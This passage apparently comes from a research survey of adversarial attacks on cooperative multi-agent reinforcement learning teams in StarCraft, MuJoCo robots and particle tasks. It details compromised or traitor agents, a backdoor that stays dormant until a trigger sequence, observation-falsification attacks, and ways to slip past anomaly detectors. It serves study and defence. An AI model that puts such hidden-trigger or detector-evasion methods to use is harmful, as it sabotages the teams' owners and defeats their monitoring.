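Li and colleagues examined games on 10m_vs_11m to find out how AMI beats a StarCraft team. The nine remaining Marines made two mistakes that a trained team normally avoids. First, they arrived at different times because some turned back or took a longer route in response to the compromised Marine. Those who arrived first faced the whole enemy army while the others were out of range, and they died before the enemy turned to the rest. Second, the Marines spread their shots over many enemies, so few enemies died and the team kept taking heavy fire. At the end, the compromised Marine walked up to the enemy and let itself be killed.

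Lanchester's square law, a standard rough model of ranged combat, explains why arriving in separate groups weakens the team so much. Under this law, an army's strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. Nine Marines together have a strength of 81, but if five arrive first and die before the other four arrive, the two groups have strengths of 25 and 16, a total of 41. Eleven enemies have a strength of 121. Even ten Marines together have only 100, so the team needs good tactics to win on this map.

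The oracle's targets match these mistakes. At the start of the battle, most Marines head directly east, but the oracle's target for Marines 3 and 7 was to go north, which takes longer. Marine 9 was already going east, and its target was to turn back west or stand still. Later, the targets for all three were to shoot at different enemies. Marines 3 and 9 responded more strongly to the compromised agent, and the oracle converged on definite targets for them. Marine 7 responded less, and the oracle's proposals for it were more spread out, in effect steering it away from the best action but not toward any particular bad one.

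This description comes from selected games on a single map, and it doesn't cover how the other nine Marines would behave if the tenth stood still. Some of the scattered fire could be normal for a team that has fallen behind.

### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues removed parts of AMI one at a time on two tasks. One was the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one more Zealot than the team. The other was HalfCheetah 6x1, a running robot whose six joints each have their own agent.

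Putting the second entropy back weakened the attack on both tasks, and on HalfCheetah the attack did worse than with no influence bonus. Replacing the oracle's targets with the uniform distribution also weakened the attack. When Li and colleagues used plain mutual information as the bonus, the attacker often did worse than Gleave's method, and increasing the bonus's weight made it do even worse. These results support their argument that rewarding mutual information trains an attacker to conform. The exact choice of distance made little difference.

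The weight $\lambda$ did matter. Of the values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, the best was 0.1 in StarCraft and 1 on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues suggest that a large bonus makes training unstable and magnifies the predictor's errors. Another, simpler reason may be that the bonus rewards influence for its own sake, so with a large enough $\lambda$ the attacker will accept less damage to the team in exchange for more influence over it.

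### How much a "black-box" attacker needs

Li and colleagues call AMI a black-box attack, and it is one in the usual sense, but training it requires a simulator of the task that provides the full state and a reward. The predictor also has to see every teammate's actions. Most importantly, the teammates themselves, or exact copies of them, must play in that simulator for as long as the attacker needs to learn. Someone could get this access by buying the same product as the target or by joining a shared system, but not by watching a few games from outside.

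Lin and colleagues needed almost the same access to train their harmful policy. AMI needs no weights, but its attacker must control an agent outright, which observation attacks don't require. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also makes this distinction.

### Attacks that leave the team at full strength

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the AMI experiments do not establish why the team fails. The compromised agent may have misled its teammates, or the team may simply have lost an ally it needed. In their own experiments, one agent acting at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply, as Lin and colleagues had found with their Stalker.

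Giving the team a spare member is one way to meet the objection. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), from much the same group as AMI, uses the map 4m_vs_3m, where three working Marines still face only three enemies after the attacker has taken the fourth. The group trained a worst-case adversary for each of the four positions, with five seeds for each. In one game, the compromised Marine moved down the map and two teammates followed it out of the battle, leaving one Marine against three enemies. In another, it stepped forward, and two damaged Marines retreated as if an ally were coming to cover them. This exposed a third Marine with little health left, which died at once.

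In the same experiments, some teams used a defence in which each agent estimates from its observations which team member is compromised. These teams stayed close to the maximum reward of 20 under attack, which shows that three Marines can beat three enemies with a hostile fourth Marine on the field if they have trained for it. The undefended teams therefore had enough Marines to win and lost because of how they fought, which may be partly because they had only trained as a team of four.

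Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further in *CuDA2* by leaving the original team intact. They trained six Marines to beat six enemies almost every time, then added one, two or three traitors alongside them. The traitors can bump into teammates and push them out of formation.

The traitors receive the team's reward with the sign reversed, plus a bonus for bringing teammates into unfamiliar positions. To detect these, Chen, Liao and colleagues train one network to imitate another that has fixed random weights. The imitation is poor on inputs it has rarely met, so its error $\Phi(s)$ serves as a measure of novelty. The bonus at each step is

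$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

When these bonuses are summed over a game with the usual discounting, every term cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. For a given novelty measure, the bonus can therefore speed up the traitor's learning without changing which policy is best. The bonus in AMI is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

For comparison, other traitors stood still, acted at random, or learned from the reversed reward alone. The stationary traitor is a useful control because the mere presence of an extra Marine is new to the team. A single traitor trained with CuDA2 reduced the win rates of VDN, QMIX and MAPPO teams more than any of these alternatives, and CuDA2's advantage over the reversed reward was clearest with two or more traitors. Traitors that learned from the reversed reward alone tended to run away. Those trained with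 CuDA2 collided with teammates at the start of the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of the teammates' sight range, repeatedly entering and leaving their observations.

Peng and colleagues attacked from outside the team. They added neutral units, which belong to neither army, and trained them to hinder a team that still had all its members. The team's win rate fell from 95% to 8% on 8m and from 96% to 0% on MMM, a map with ten units of three types on each side. These results show that a trained team can collapse even when none of its members is compromised.

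### One agent with a hidden trigger

*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest win rates from a later attack through a single teammate. They retrained one agent of an already trained team so that it plays normally until a nearby enemy unit makes a particular sequence of ordinary game moves over four or five time steps. The agent then works against the team for 20 steps on 8m and 3m, or 40 on 2s3z. Security researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. The attacker could be a participant who contributes an agent to a shared team, or a contractor the owner hired to train it.

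Fang and colleagues borrow AMI's idea of rewarding influence in one direction only, from the compromised agent to its teammates, but they measure this influence differently. They let all the agents act normally for one step and record what the teammates do next. Then they rewind the simulator and the agents' memories, have the compromised agent take its harmful action instead, and count how many teammates change their next action. This measures the influence exactly, whereas AMI relies on a predictor. But it requires even more control over the simulator, and they leave a black-box version for later work.

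The count makes up half of the agent's reward while the backdoor is active. The other half measures how close the teammates' observations come to a failure state. Fang and colleagues found this state by searching recorded games for the moment with the lowest reward.

| Map | Training method | Original team | Backdoor present but not triggered | Backdoor triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% |
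| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

The zeros on 3m are the weakest evidence about deception because the map has only three Marines on each side, so turning one leaves two against three. The QMIX team's reward there fell to 2.28, which corresponds to less damage than it takes to kill one enemy Marine, but two loyal Marines without a traitor might not have done much better. On 8m, seven loyal Marines remain against eight, yet teams trained with VDN or QMIX still lost more than 95% of their games. MAPPO teams held up better on every map.

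The behaviour resembles what Li and colleagues saw. The compromised agent left the main battle but stayed within sight, and some teammates moved to bad positions in response. During the attack, the loyal agents moved more, shot less and no longer concentrated their fire.

Fang and colleagues also tested each half of the reward separately against the VDN team. Using only the failure state cut the team's win rate by 84.4% of its original value, compared with 96.7% for both halves together. Using only the count of changed actions cut it by 16.4%, leaving the team winning about 80% of its games. Getting teammates to act differently at the next step is evidently a poor goal by itself, which is also why AMI has an oracle. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) describes an earlier version of the attack, which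 combined influence with a simple reversal of the agent's reward and cut the win rate by 91.6% of its original value.

Until the trigger appears, the win rate is only 2 to 7 percentage points lower than before, so the team's owner would notice little. More testing of the same kind might not help. Sun and Wang prove that a team that observes only its planned actions, the states and the rewards cannot in general work out how much harm a hidden compromised member could do, because that member may be doing less harm than it could.

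## Driving a simulated robot team towards a chosen failure state

In StarCraft, a compromised agent picks from a short list of moves, and the main result is whether the team wins. Simulated robots show the effects of an attack in finer detail, because a motor can push by any amount within its range and the team's reward falls gradually as the robot slows down. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness of Cooperative MARL*, attacked simulated robot teams in Multi-Agent MuJoCo.

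Their attack, cMBA, falsifies the observations of one or more agents. The attacker learns to predict how the body moves and chooses a failure state, meaning one in which the team would do badly. At every time step, it looks for the false observation that should bring the body closest to that state at the next step. Weng and colleagues had used the same idea against single agents in 2019.

Pham and colleagues tested cMBA on four teams. Ant (4x2) is a four-legged robot with four agents, each moving two joints. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, tested once with two agents of three joints each (2x3) and once with six agents of one joint each (6x1). Walker2d (2x3) is an upright two-legged robot with two agents. All the teams learned through MADDPG, a method for continuous actions. In MADDPG, each agent has its own policy and, during training only, its own critic with access to every agent's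 observations and actions.

### One step of the attack

At time step $t$ the attacker solves

$$\min_{\Delta s} \; d(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{fail}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t), \quad a^i_t = \pi^i(s^i_t + \Delta s^i), \quad \lVert \Delta s^i \rVert_p \le \epsilon.$$

Here $s^i_t$ is agent $i$'s observation, $\Delta s^i$ is the change the attacker makes to it, $f$ is the learned model of the body, and $d$ is the squared distance. For agents that the attacker leaves alone, $\Delta s^i$ is zero. The false readings must also stay within the range allowed for the state. The attacker judges changes within the limit $\epsilon$ only by the predicted distance, so it doesn't favor smaller ones.

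The model $f$ receives the true state, because a false sensor reading changes what the agent does but not where the body is. The attacker can therefore reduce the distance only by changing actions. The chain rule gives the direction in which to shift the observation:

$$\nabla_{\Delta s^i}\, d = \left(\frac{\partial \pi^i}{\partial s^i}\right)^{\top} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial a^i}\right)^{\top} 2\,(\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{fail}).$$

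From right to left, the factors are the gap between the predicted state and the failure state, the effect of the agent's action on the predicted state, and the effect of the observation on the action.

The search, called projected gradient descent, starts by randomly shifting every reading up or down by $\epsilon$. It then computes the agents' actions, predicts the next state, moves the false observation slightly against the gradient, and trims any change over the limit. Pham and colleagues repeat this 30 times at each time step.

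In an invented example, a robot moves at speed 2, and the failure state is speed 0. For each extra unit of observed speed, an agent's push falls by 0.5, and so does the robot's next speed. The limit $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the step size is 0.04, and the search happens to start at −0.1.

| Round (invented numbers) | Change to observed speed | Predicted next speed | Change after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
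| 1 | −0.100 | 2.050 | −0.018 |
| 2 | −0.018 | 2.009 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 1.969 | 0.141, trimmed to 0.100 |

With the final change, the predicted speed is 1.95. The robot loses only 2.5% of its speed in that time step, but the attacker starts again from the slower state in the next step. A change this small often has no effect in StarCraft, but here it slightly alters how a joint moves.

The attack by Lin and colleagues can select a harmful action that no small change to the observation will produce. cMBA searches only the actions that the permitted changes can produce, but it plans a single step ahead instead of over the whole game.

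### Learning how the body moves

Pham and colleagues train the model $f$, a neural network, to predict the next state from the current state and the joint action. They fit it to recorded transitions by minimising the squared error of its predictions. The recordings cover both the trained team and a robot moving at random, because half-trained or damaged teams reach states that a good team never visits.

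The model's predictions don't have to be very accurate. On Ant, the error on test data was 1.241 before any training and 0.33 for the best model, which was trained on a million transitions with 100 passes through them. A model trained on 200,000 transitions with a single pass still had an error of 0.79, yet the attack worked about as well with it. The attacker needs to know roughly which way a joint's movement will push the body, and a crude model may be enough for that. Pham and colleagues compared the three models in attacks on one agent of one robot, and did not test how inaccurate a model can be before the attack fails.

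They present the learned model as less demanding than the approach of Lin and colleagues, but they wrongly say that approach needs full control of all the agents. It needs control of only one. Recording random movements of the whole body, by contrast, requires control of every joint, at least for a while. The learned model's advantage is that the attacker needn't practise harming the team or observe its reward.

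The attacker also needs the agent's weights to compute how the agent's observation affects its action. Pham and colleagues point out that an attacker could estimate this by trying slightly different observations and watching how the action changes, but all their experiments use the weights. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou therefore class cMBA as a white-box attack.

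### How much reward the teams lost

Pham and colleagues compared cMBA with uniform noise, Gaussian noise, and a version of the StarCraft attack that they adapted to continuous actions. For the last, they trained a harmful policy for one agent over a million time steps, then used repeated small steps of the fast gradient sign method to push the agent towards that policy's actions. They report the following results for an attack on one agent in Ant, with each reading changed by at most 0.1.

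| Attack | Total reward | Reward lost | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,646 | – | 1,000 |
| Uniform noise | 1,664 | 982 | 1,000 |
| Gaussian noise | 1,548 | 1,097 | 891 |
| Adapted StarCraft attack | 903 | 1,743 | 1,000 |
| cMBA | 367 | 2,279 | 738 |

Under cMBA the robot flipped over, which ended the episode early. (Pham and colleagues also give 409 and 440 as the step at which this happened, so 738 may be an average over several episodes.) The team lost 86% of its reward, compared with 66% under the adapted StarCraft attack and 37% under uniform noise.

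Elsewhere, the paper reports how much more reward the team lost under cMBA than under each alternative. By that measure, cMBA did 31% more damage than the adapted attack in the table above. The next table gives the other comparisons. The paper doesn't specify which alternative each two-agent figure refers to, so listing them in the same order as the one-agent figures is an assumption.

| Team | Agents attacked | Limit on the change | Extra loss compared with adapted attack | Compared with Gaussian noise | Compared with uniform noise |
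|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (4x2) | 1 | 0.05 per reading | 42% | 340% | 573% |
| Ant (4x2) | 2 | 0.025 per reading | 68% | 522% | 713% |
| HalfCheetah (6x1) | 1 | 1.0 in total | 156% | 37% | 42% |

The largest percentages are mostly due to random noise doing little harm when the limit is tight. For a joint angle in radians, a limit of 0.05 is about three degrees. The comparison with the adapted attack is more informative, but that attack was sometimes weak. On HalfCheetah, it reduced reward only about half as much as random noise did.

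With two of Ant's four agents under attack, cMBA beat the alternatives in five of six settings and brought the reward close to zero or below it. The paper's appendix shows that the adapted StarCraft attack did more damage than cMBA on Walker2d when the limit per reading was 0.2 or less, although Pham and colleagues conclude that cMBA did best in every environment.

### Choosing which agents to deceive

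An attacker who can reach every agent but may deceive only $n_v$ of them at a time has to choose. Trying every combination at every time step quickly becomes expensive. Pham and colleagues instead let a small neural network $W$ divide the perturbation among the agents, so that during the search each agent acts on

$$s^i_t + W_i(s_t; \theta)\,\Delta s^i, \qquad W_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i W_i = 1.$$

The search adjusts the perturbations and the network's weights $\theta$ together, in the direction that reduces the predicted distance to the failure state. Agents receive larger shares when deceiving them reduces this distance more. After the last round, the attacker deceives only the $n_v$ agents with the largest shares.

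The attacker then applies the full $\Delta s^i$ to each agent it keeps. The search had tested only a fraction of $\Delta s^i$, alongside perturbations to agents that the attacker later dropped. This mismatch may explain why the attack did as well or better when Pham and colleagues reran the ordinary search on the chosen agents. Choosing agents this way also requires the whole team's observations.

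On HalfCheetah (6x1), with a limit of 0.05 per reading, the learned choice removed 33% more reward than attacking a fixed agent, 80% more than a random choice, and 35% more than a "greedy" choice. For Ant (4x2), Pham and colleagues write that the learned choice can lower the reward by up to 30% more than attacking a fixed agent, 267% more than a random choice, and 486% more than a greedy one. They don't give the limit or the rewards behind these Ant figures.

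If Pham and colleagues calculated the Ant figures as they did for HalfCheetah, the percentages compare amounts of reward lost, not shares of the team's original reward. For every 1,000 points lost under the learned choice, the team would lose 769 with a fixed agent, 272 with a random choice and 171 with a greedy one. "Up to" suggests that each figure comes from the most favourable setting. The 267% advantage over a random choice is doubtful because they also give 267% as the gain from running the ordinary search again after the learned choice. Only the 30% advantage over a fixed agent reappears in their conclusion.

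Surprisingly, the greedy choice usually did less damage than attacking the best fixed agent throughout. At each time step, it runs the full search on every possible set of agents and attacks the set with the smallest predicted distance to the failure state, so no other method should do much better at minimizing that distance. But getting closest to the failure state at the next step evidently doesn't always reduce the team's reward the most over an episode. Switching agents may itself be a handicap, since a leg can recover when the attacker leaves it alone for a moment.

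### What counts as failure

Pham and colleagues have no general procedure for choosing the failure state and rely on their knowledge of each robot. For Walker2d they chose a body height of zero, because an episode ends when the robot falls. For HalfCheetah they chose a forward speed of zero, and for Ant a speed of zero in both horizontal directions.

For a robot that should run forwards, running backwards is even worse than standing still, yet an attacker who minimises the distance to zero speed would slow down a robot that was already doing so. In the standard Ant task, the robot also earns a point per time step for staying upright, so one that stood still without effort for all 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 points. The attacked Ant collected 367. The attacker pushed the robot towards the failure state, and much of the damage occurred on the way there.

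*c-MBA*, the code for the version Pham and colleagues published in 2023, includes a variant that learns the failure state from data. It also adds experiments in the multi-agent particle environments.

Later attacks avoid the choice by using the critic left over from training. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacks particle teams in which three agents chase one prey or six chase two. It searches for false observations that lower the critic's estimate of future reward, then alters the resulting actions. Because the critic can be wrong, the attack also includes a bonus for moving the actions far from the original ones.

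While SAJA searches for a false observation, it also feeds that observation to its critic, so the critic's estimate can fall even if the agents act no worse. cMBA avoids this weakness. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that planning one step at a time is short-sighted, since a better attacker might accept little damage now to lead the team into a trap later. They compared SAJA with random noise and with each of its two halves alone, but not with cMBA.

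*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on individual robot controllers that keeps the method's learned model of the body. It replaces the hand-chosen failure state with a learned score for unsafe states, and the controller's weights with a substitute that the attacker trains on demonstrations.

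Some failures do not reduce the reward. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks on teams trained to respect safety limits, including a six-agent HalfCheetah. When no reading could be off by more than 0.08, the attack that raised the safety cost most chose actions with a *high* predicted reward. An owner who monitored only the reward would have had no warning. An attacker who chose zero speed as the failure state would have pushed the team in the opposite direction.

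### Teammates that share a body

The agents share a body, so lost reward is again weak evidence that the compromised agent misled its teammates. cMBA is not designed to mislead them, since its model predicts where the body will go next but not how the other agents will then react.

The other agents may reduce the damage. To allow for this, the safety attack chooses actions for the compromised agents that would do harm even after the best correction the others could make within a set limit. In a six-agent driving task, the other agents' actions changed more from one step to the next as the safety cost rose. They may have been trying to compensate, but confused agents might behave the same way.

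A simple control would be to switch off one of Ant's legs, or move it at random, and measure the reward that the other three still earn. Pham and colleagues compared only ways of falsifying observations, so their results don't show how much of the loss a disabled leg would have caused.

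## Attacks without access to the team's networks

Lin and colleagues and Pham and colleagues both computed their false observations using the weights of the agent they were attacking, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Two more recent groups did not use the target's weights. One trained copies of the agents by imitation and used the copies' weights instead. The other used no copies, and one of its two attacks works without seeing any observations.

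### Choosing an agent and an action at every step

In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen and colleagues present AdapAM, an attack that falsifies one agent's observation at a time. At each time step, a learned selector uses the full state of the game to pick an agent $i_t$, which can differ from the previous one, and a harmful action $\tilde{a}_t$ for it to take.

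The selector has two parts. The first gives a probability for each agent. The second receives the state and the identity of the chosen agent, and gives a probability for each of that agent's actions:

$$\pi_\phi(i_t, \tilde{a}_t \mid s_t) = C_1(i_t \mid s_t)\; C_2(\tilde{a}_t \mid s_t, i_t).$$

On 27m_vs_30m, each of the 27 Marines has 36 actions, so a single network would need 972 outputs, one for each combination of agent and action. The two parts need 27 outputs for the agents and 36 for the actions.

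Chen and colleagues train the selector with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method that also rewards varied choices, so that the learner keeps exploring. The selector's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed. A critic network learns to match the target

$$y = -r_t + \gamma\,(Q' - \alpha \log p'),$$

where $Q'$ is the critic's value for the selector's choice at the next time step, $p'$ is the probability with which the selector made that choice, and $\alpha$ sets how much variety counts. Because $Q'$ covers the rest of the game, the selector can give up some immediate damage for more later, as the harmful policy of Lin and colleagues could. The new freedom is in the choice of agent. The attacker can disturb a Marine that is about to kill an enemy, and at the next step one that is about to retreat to safety.

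### Copies in place of weights

To make an agent take the chosen action, the attacker needs to know how the agent's network reacts to small changes in its input. AdapAM gets this from the copies, which learn from recorded pairs of observations and actions. For each agent, Chen and colleagues train two networks against each other. The copy outputs an action for each observation, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the copy's actions from the real agent's. As the discriminator improves, the copy has to match the agent more closely for its actions to be classified as the agent's.

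The attacker then looks for the false observation $\tilde{o}$ that minimises

$$\lVert o - \tilde{o} \rVert_2 + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq \tilde{a}} Z(a \mid \tilde{o}) - Z(\tilde{a} \mid \tilde{o}),\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the score the copy gives to an action. Suppose the copy scores shooting at 2.0 and retreating at 1.5, and the attacker wants a retreat. The second term is then 0.5, and it falls to zero once retreating catches up. After that only the first term counts, so the search prefers the smallest change that works.

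A change just large enough to alter the copy's action may not alter the real agent's, because the real agent may react slightly differently. Chen and colleagues took their method of finding such changes from Carlini and Wagner, partly for its 100% success rate, but Carlini and Wagner had access to the weights of the networks they attacked. The copies also respond only to the current observation, whereas a standard QMIX agent uses earlier ones too.

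Chen and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, which is accurate for the team's networks, but the attacker still needs much other information and access. The selector takes the full state as input during both training and the attack, and training it requires many games with the real team and a record of the reward. The threat model also lets the attacker control the chosen agent's actions during training, although the published training procedure sends false observations instead. In their comparison of earlier work, Andam and colleagues list AdapAM as needing observations, actions, rewards and the environment.

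### What AdapAM did to eight teams

Chen and colleagues attacked QMIX teams on four StarCraft maps, in two drills in the Google Research Football simulator, and in two particle tasks. They also re-ran four earlier attacks, including AMCA, which searches for the most important agents and then falsifies their observations. The first six rows of the table show win rates and the last two show rewards. Lower values are worse for the team in both cases.

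| Task | No attack | AdapAM | Noise on all agents | AMCA | AMI | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z (9 agents) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| 8m (8 agents) | 100% | 0% | 6% | 17% | 25% | 32% |
| bane_vs_bane (24 agents) | 100% | 22% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| 27m_vs_30m (27 agents) | 94% | 28% | 23% | 31% | 39% | 47% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
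| Football, 3_vs_1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| Spread | −547.0 | −1,059.5 | −1,056.9 | −1,018.5 | −1,006.2 | −968.3 |
| Reference | −9.7 | −38.8 | −37.7 | −36.6 | −36.8 | −35.1 |

These results are for an attack at every time step. When Chen and colleagues attacked only 15% to 50% of the steps, AdapAM still usually did more damage than the other methods.

AdapAM beat both smaller StarCraft teams in every game. The 8m team still earned a reward of 9.57. Killing all eight enemies earns 13.75 before the bonus for winning, so the team did about 70% of the possible damage. The two larger teams, with 24 and 27 agents, won more than a fifth of their games. The attacker could deceive only one agent on each team at a time.

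AdapAM deceives one agent at a time, but its selector can switch to a different agent at every step, so the attacker must be able to alter every agent's observations. An attacker who has broken into only one robot could not carry out the attack as tested.

### How fair the comparison is

The re-run attacks did less damage than the original results might suggest. Lin and colleagues left the team they attacked without a win, but on a different map with only five agents. The re-run of AMI may also have differed from the original attack. Chen and colleagues describe AMI as learning from mutual information, a goal Li and colleagues had rejected because it made the attack worse. The description may just be imprecise, but if the re-run did use mutual information, it tested a weaker version of AMI.

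The noise column has a similar mismatch. Chen and colleagues describe the noise attack as random perturbations of every agent's observations, but they attribute it to *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where the attack on observations is designed to make the best action less likely. Whatever its exact form, the re-run version changed observations much more than AdapAM did. On 8m, its largest change to any input was 0.33, against 0.12 for AdapAM and 0.15 for the attack by Lin and colleagues. Across all eight tasks, AdapAM's largest changes were between 0.10 and 0.19, and the noise attack's were between 0.31 and 0.40.

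The table also doesn't show how much results varied between runs. AdapAM's reward on 1c3s5z was 9.02, compared with 9.36 for the noise attack, and a gap that small could be due to chance. The gap between AdapAM and the attack by Lin and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because it appears in all eight tasks and AdapAM used smaller perturbations. It suggests that being able to switch agents helps an attacker more than having one agent's weights. Chen and colleagues would have had to run AdapAM with the real weights as well to measure how much using copies weakened the attack.

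### The particle tasks

In Spread, the agents lose reward for every landmark that no agent is near. AdapAM nearly doubled this loss, from 547 to 1,059. Reference also requires communication. In its standard form, each of the two agents knows only its partner's target landmark and must signal it to the partner. AdapAM quadrupled the loss in Reference, from 9.7 to 38.8. Because that loss was close to zero to begin with, the larger proportional increase does not show that Reference is the more fragile task.

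The choice of attack mattered less here than in StarCraft. The re-run of Lin and colleagues' attack, which always deceived the same agent, did 82% as much damage as AdapAM in Spread and 87% as much in Reference. On the StarCraft map 8m, it did 52% as much, measured by reward. A likely reason is that the particle teams are small. The standard version of Spread has three agents, so an attack that selects its target has few to choose from, and one agent in the wrong place leaves a landmark uncovered.

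Neither task includes a comparison with an agent that stands still, so it is again unclear how much of the extra loss comes from the teammates. This uncertainty matters most in Reference, where a deceived agent may also send its partner to the wrong landmark.

### Robust training and detection

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments on teams trained with ROMANCE, which exposes a team to a variety of attackers to make it more robust. It gave almost no protection against AdapAM. These teams still won no games on 1c3s5z, 8m and the two football drills, and won 24% on bane_vs_bane and 29% on 27m_vs_30m, one or two percentage points more than the ordinary teams. They also won fewer games than the ordinary teams when nobody attacked them, for example 84% instead of 94% on 27m_vs_30m.

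In Spread, the robust team's reward was lower than the non-robust team's before the attack (−596) and slightly higher after it (−1,024). Chen and colleagues write that AdapAM was the most effective attack on the robust teams in all cases. In their table, however, the noise attack was more effective on the two large maps, where the robust teams won only 21% and 25% of their games under it.

To test how conspicuous the attacks were, they used a detector that Kazari, Shereen and Dán describe in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each agent learns to predict its teammates' actions from its own observations. It then gives each teammate a normality score over the last $w$ time steps,

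$$c_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} \log \frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)},$$

where $p_l(a_l)$ is the predicted probability of the action the teammate actually took. The score is zero if the teammate always does what seemed most likely. Suppose the prediction is 80% for shooting and 10% for retreating. A retreat then contributes $\log(0.1/0.8) = -2.08$, but averaged over ten steps, a single retreat lowers the score by only about 0.2. The detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

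Kazari and colleagues had tested the detector on teams with one fixed compromised agent, and it worked very well. They measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random normal one. On 2s3z, the AUC was 1 for an action attack and 0.999 for an observation attack. In a particle task where three agents hunt a prey, the figures were 0.980 and 0.960.

The detector did worse against AdapAM. Chen and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of the detector's alarms that were correct with the share of attacks it caught. A perfect score is 1.

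| Task | AdapAM | AMCA | Lin and colleagues | AMI | Noise on all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Spread | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Reference | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The detector averages over time for each teammate separately, so each score probably has time to recover when an attacker keeps switching agents. But F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test data. A detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.67 if half the cases were attacks, and far less if one in 27 were. If Chen and colleagues scored each agent separately, F1 would be low for an attack on one Marine out of 27, partly because attacks were rare in the data, and high for an attack on all 27, which fits the pattern in the table.

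Chen and colleagues did not train AdapAM to avoid the detector. Kazari and colleagues show how an attacker could do so, by adding a weighted normality score to its reward. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) tests a later detector for continuous actions on four benchmark tasks. This detector reached an AUC above 0.95 against the most damaging attacks. It checks for a lasting shift in one agent's behaviour, which may again be hard to find if the attacker keeps moving between agents.

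### Making teammates disagree about what they see

The attacker in Andam and colleagues' *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* sees the agents' observations but not their actions, the reward or the full state, so it can't train a copy of the team's networks or find out which actions are harmful. It can only try to make the agents' observations inconsistent with one another. Marines that concentrate their fire have to agree on which enemy is weakest, so if each sees a different one as the weakest, they will shoot at different targets.

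The attack, which Andam and colleagues call Misalign in some places and Align in others, uses the fact that teammates looking at the same scene receive similar information. While the team works normally, the attacker collects observations and trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of all the others, $o_{-i}$. Its average error is

$$J(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big(f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i\big)^2.$$

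Once training is over, a large error indicates that the agents' views don't fit together. The attacker therefore looks for changes that make the error as large as possible, while no reading changes by more than $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta} \; J(\mathbf{o} + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

In an invented example, two Marines see two enemies with 50% and 55% health, and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If the attacker raises every reading by 0.1, the Marines still agree and the predictor's error hardly changes. If the attacker shows the first Marine 60% and 45%, and the second Marine 40% and 65%, the readings contradict each other and the error is large. The first Marine then shoots the second enemy, and the second Marine shoots the first enemy.

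The search uses projected gradient descent, as cMBA does, but with the sign reversed to increase the predictor's error. It takes ten steps by default, though Andam and colleagues found that one was often enough. The search begins at the true observations, where a perfect predictor would have no error and therefore no gradient. The actual predictor makes small mistakes there, which determine the direction in which the observations first change.

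### A perturbation that needs no observations

The second attack uses no information from the game at all. Andam and colleagues choose the changes so that each agent's readings move in an unrelated direction, perpendicular to the others'. They use this method instead of random noise, which would be the obvious choice for such an attacker. The directions can't all be opposite to one another, because with three agents at least two would have to move the same way.

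The rows of a Hadamard matrix have this property. Every entry is $+1$ or $-1$, and any two rows agree in exactly half their positions:

$$\begin{bmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{bmatrix}$$

The attacker gives each agent a different row of this matrix, multiplied by $\epsilon$. The first agent's four readings all rise, while the second agent's alternately rise and fall. Each reading changes by the full amount allowed.

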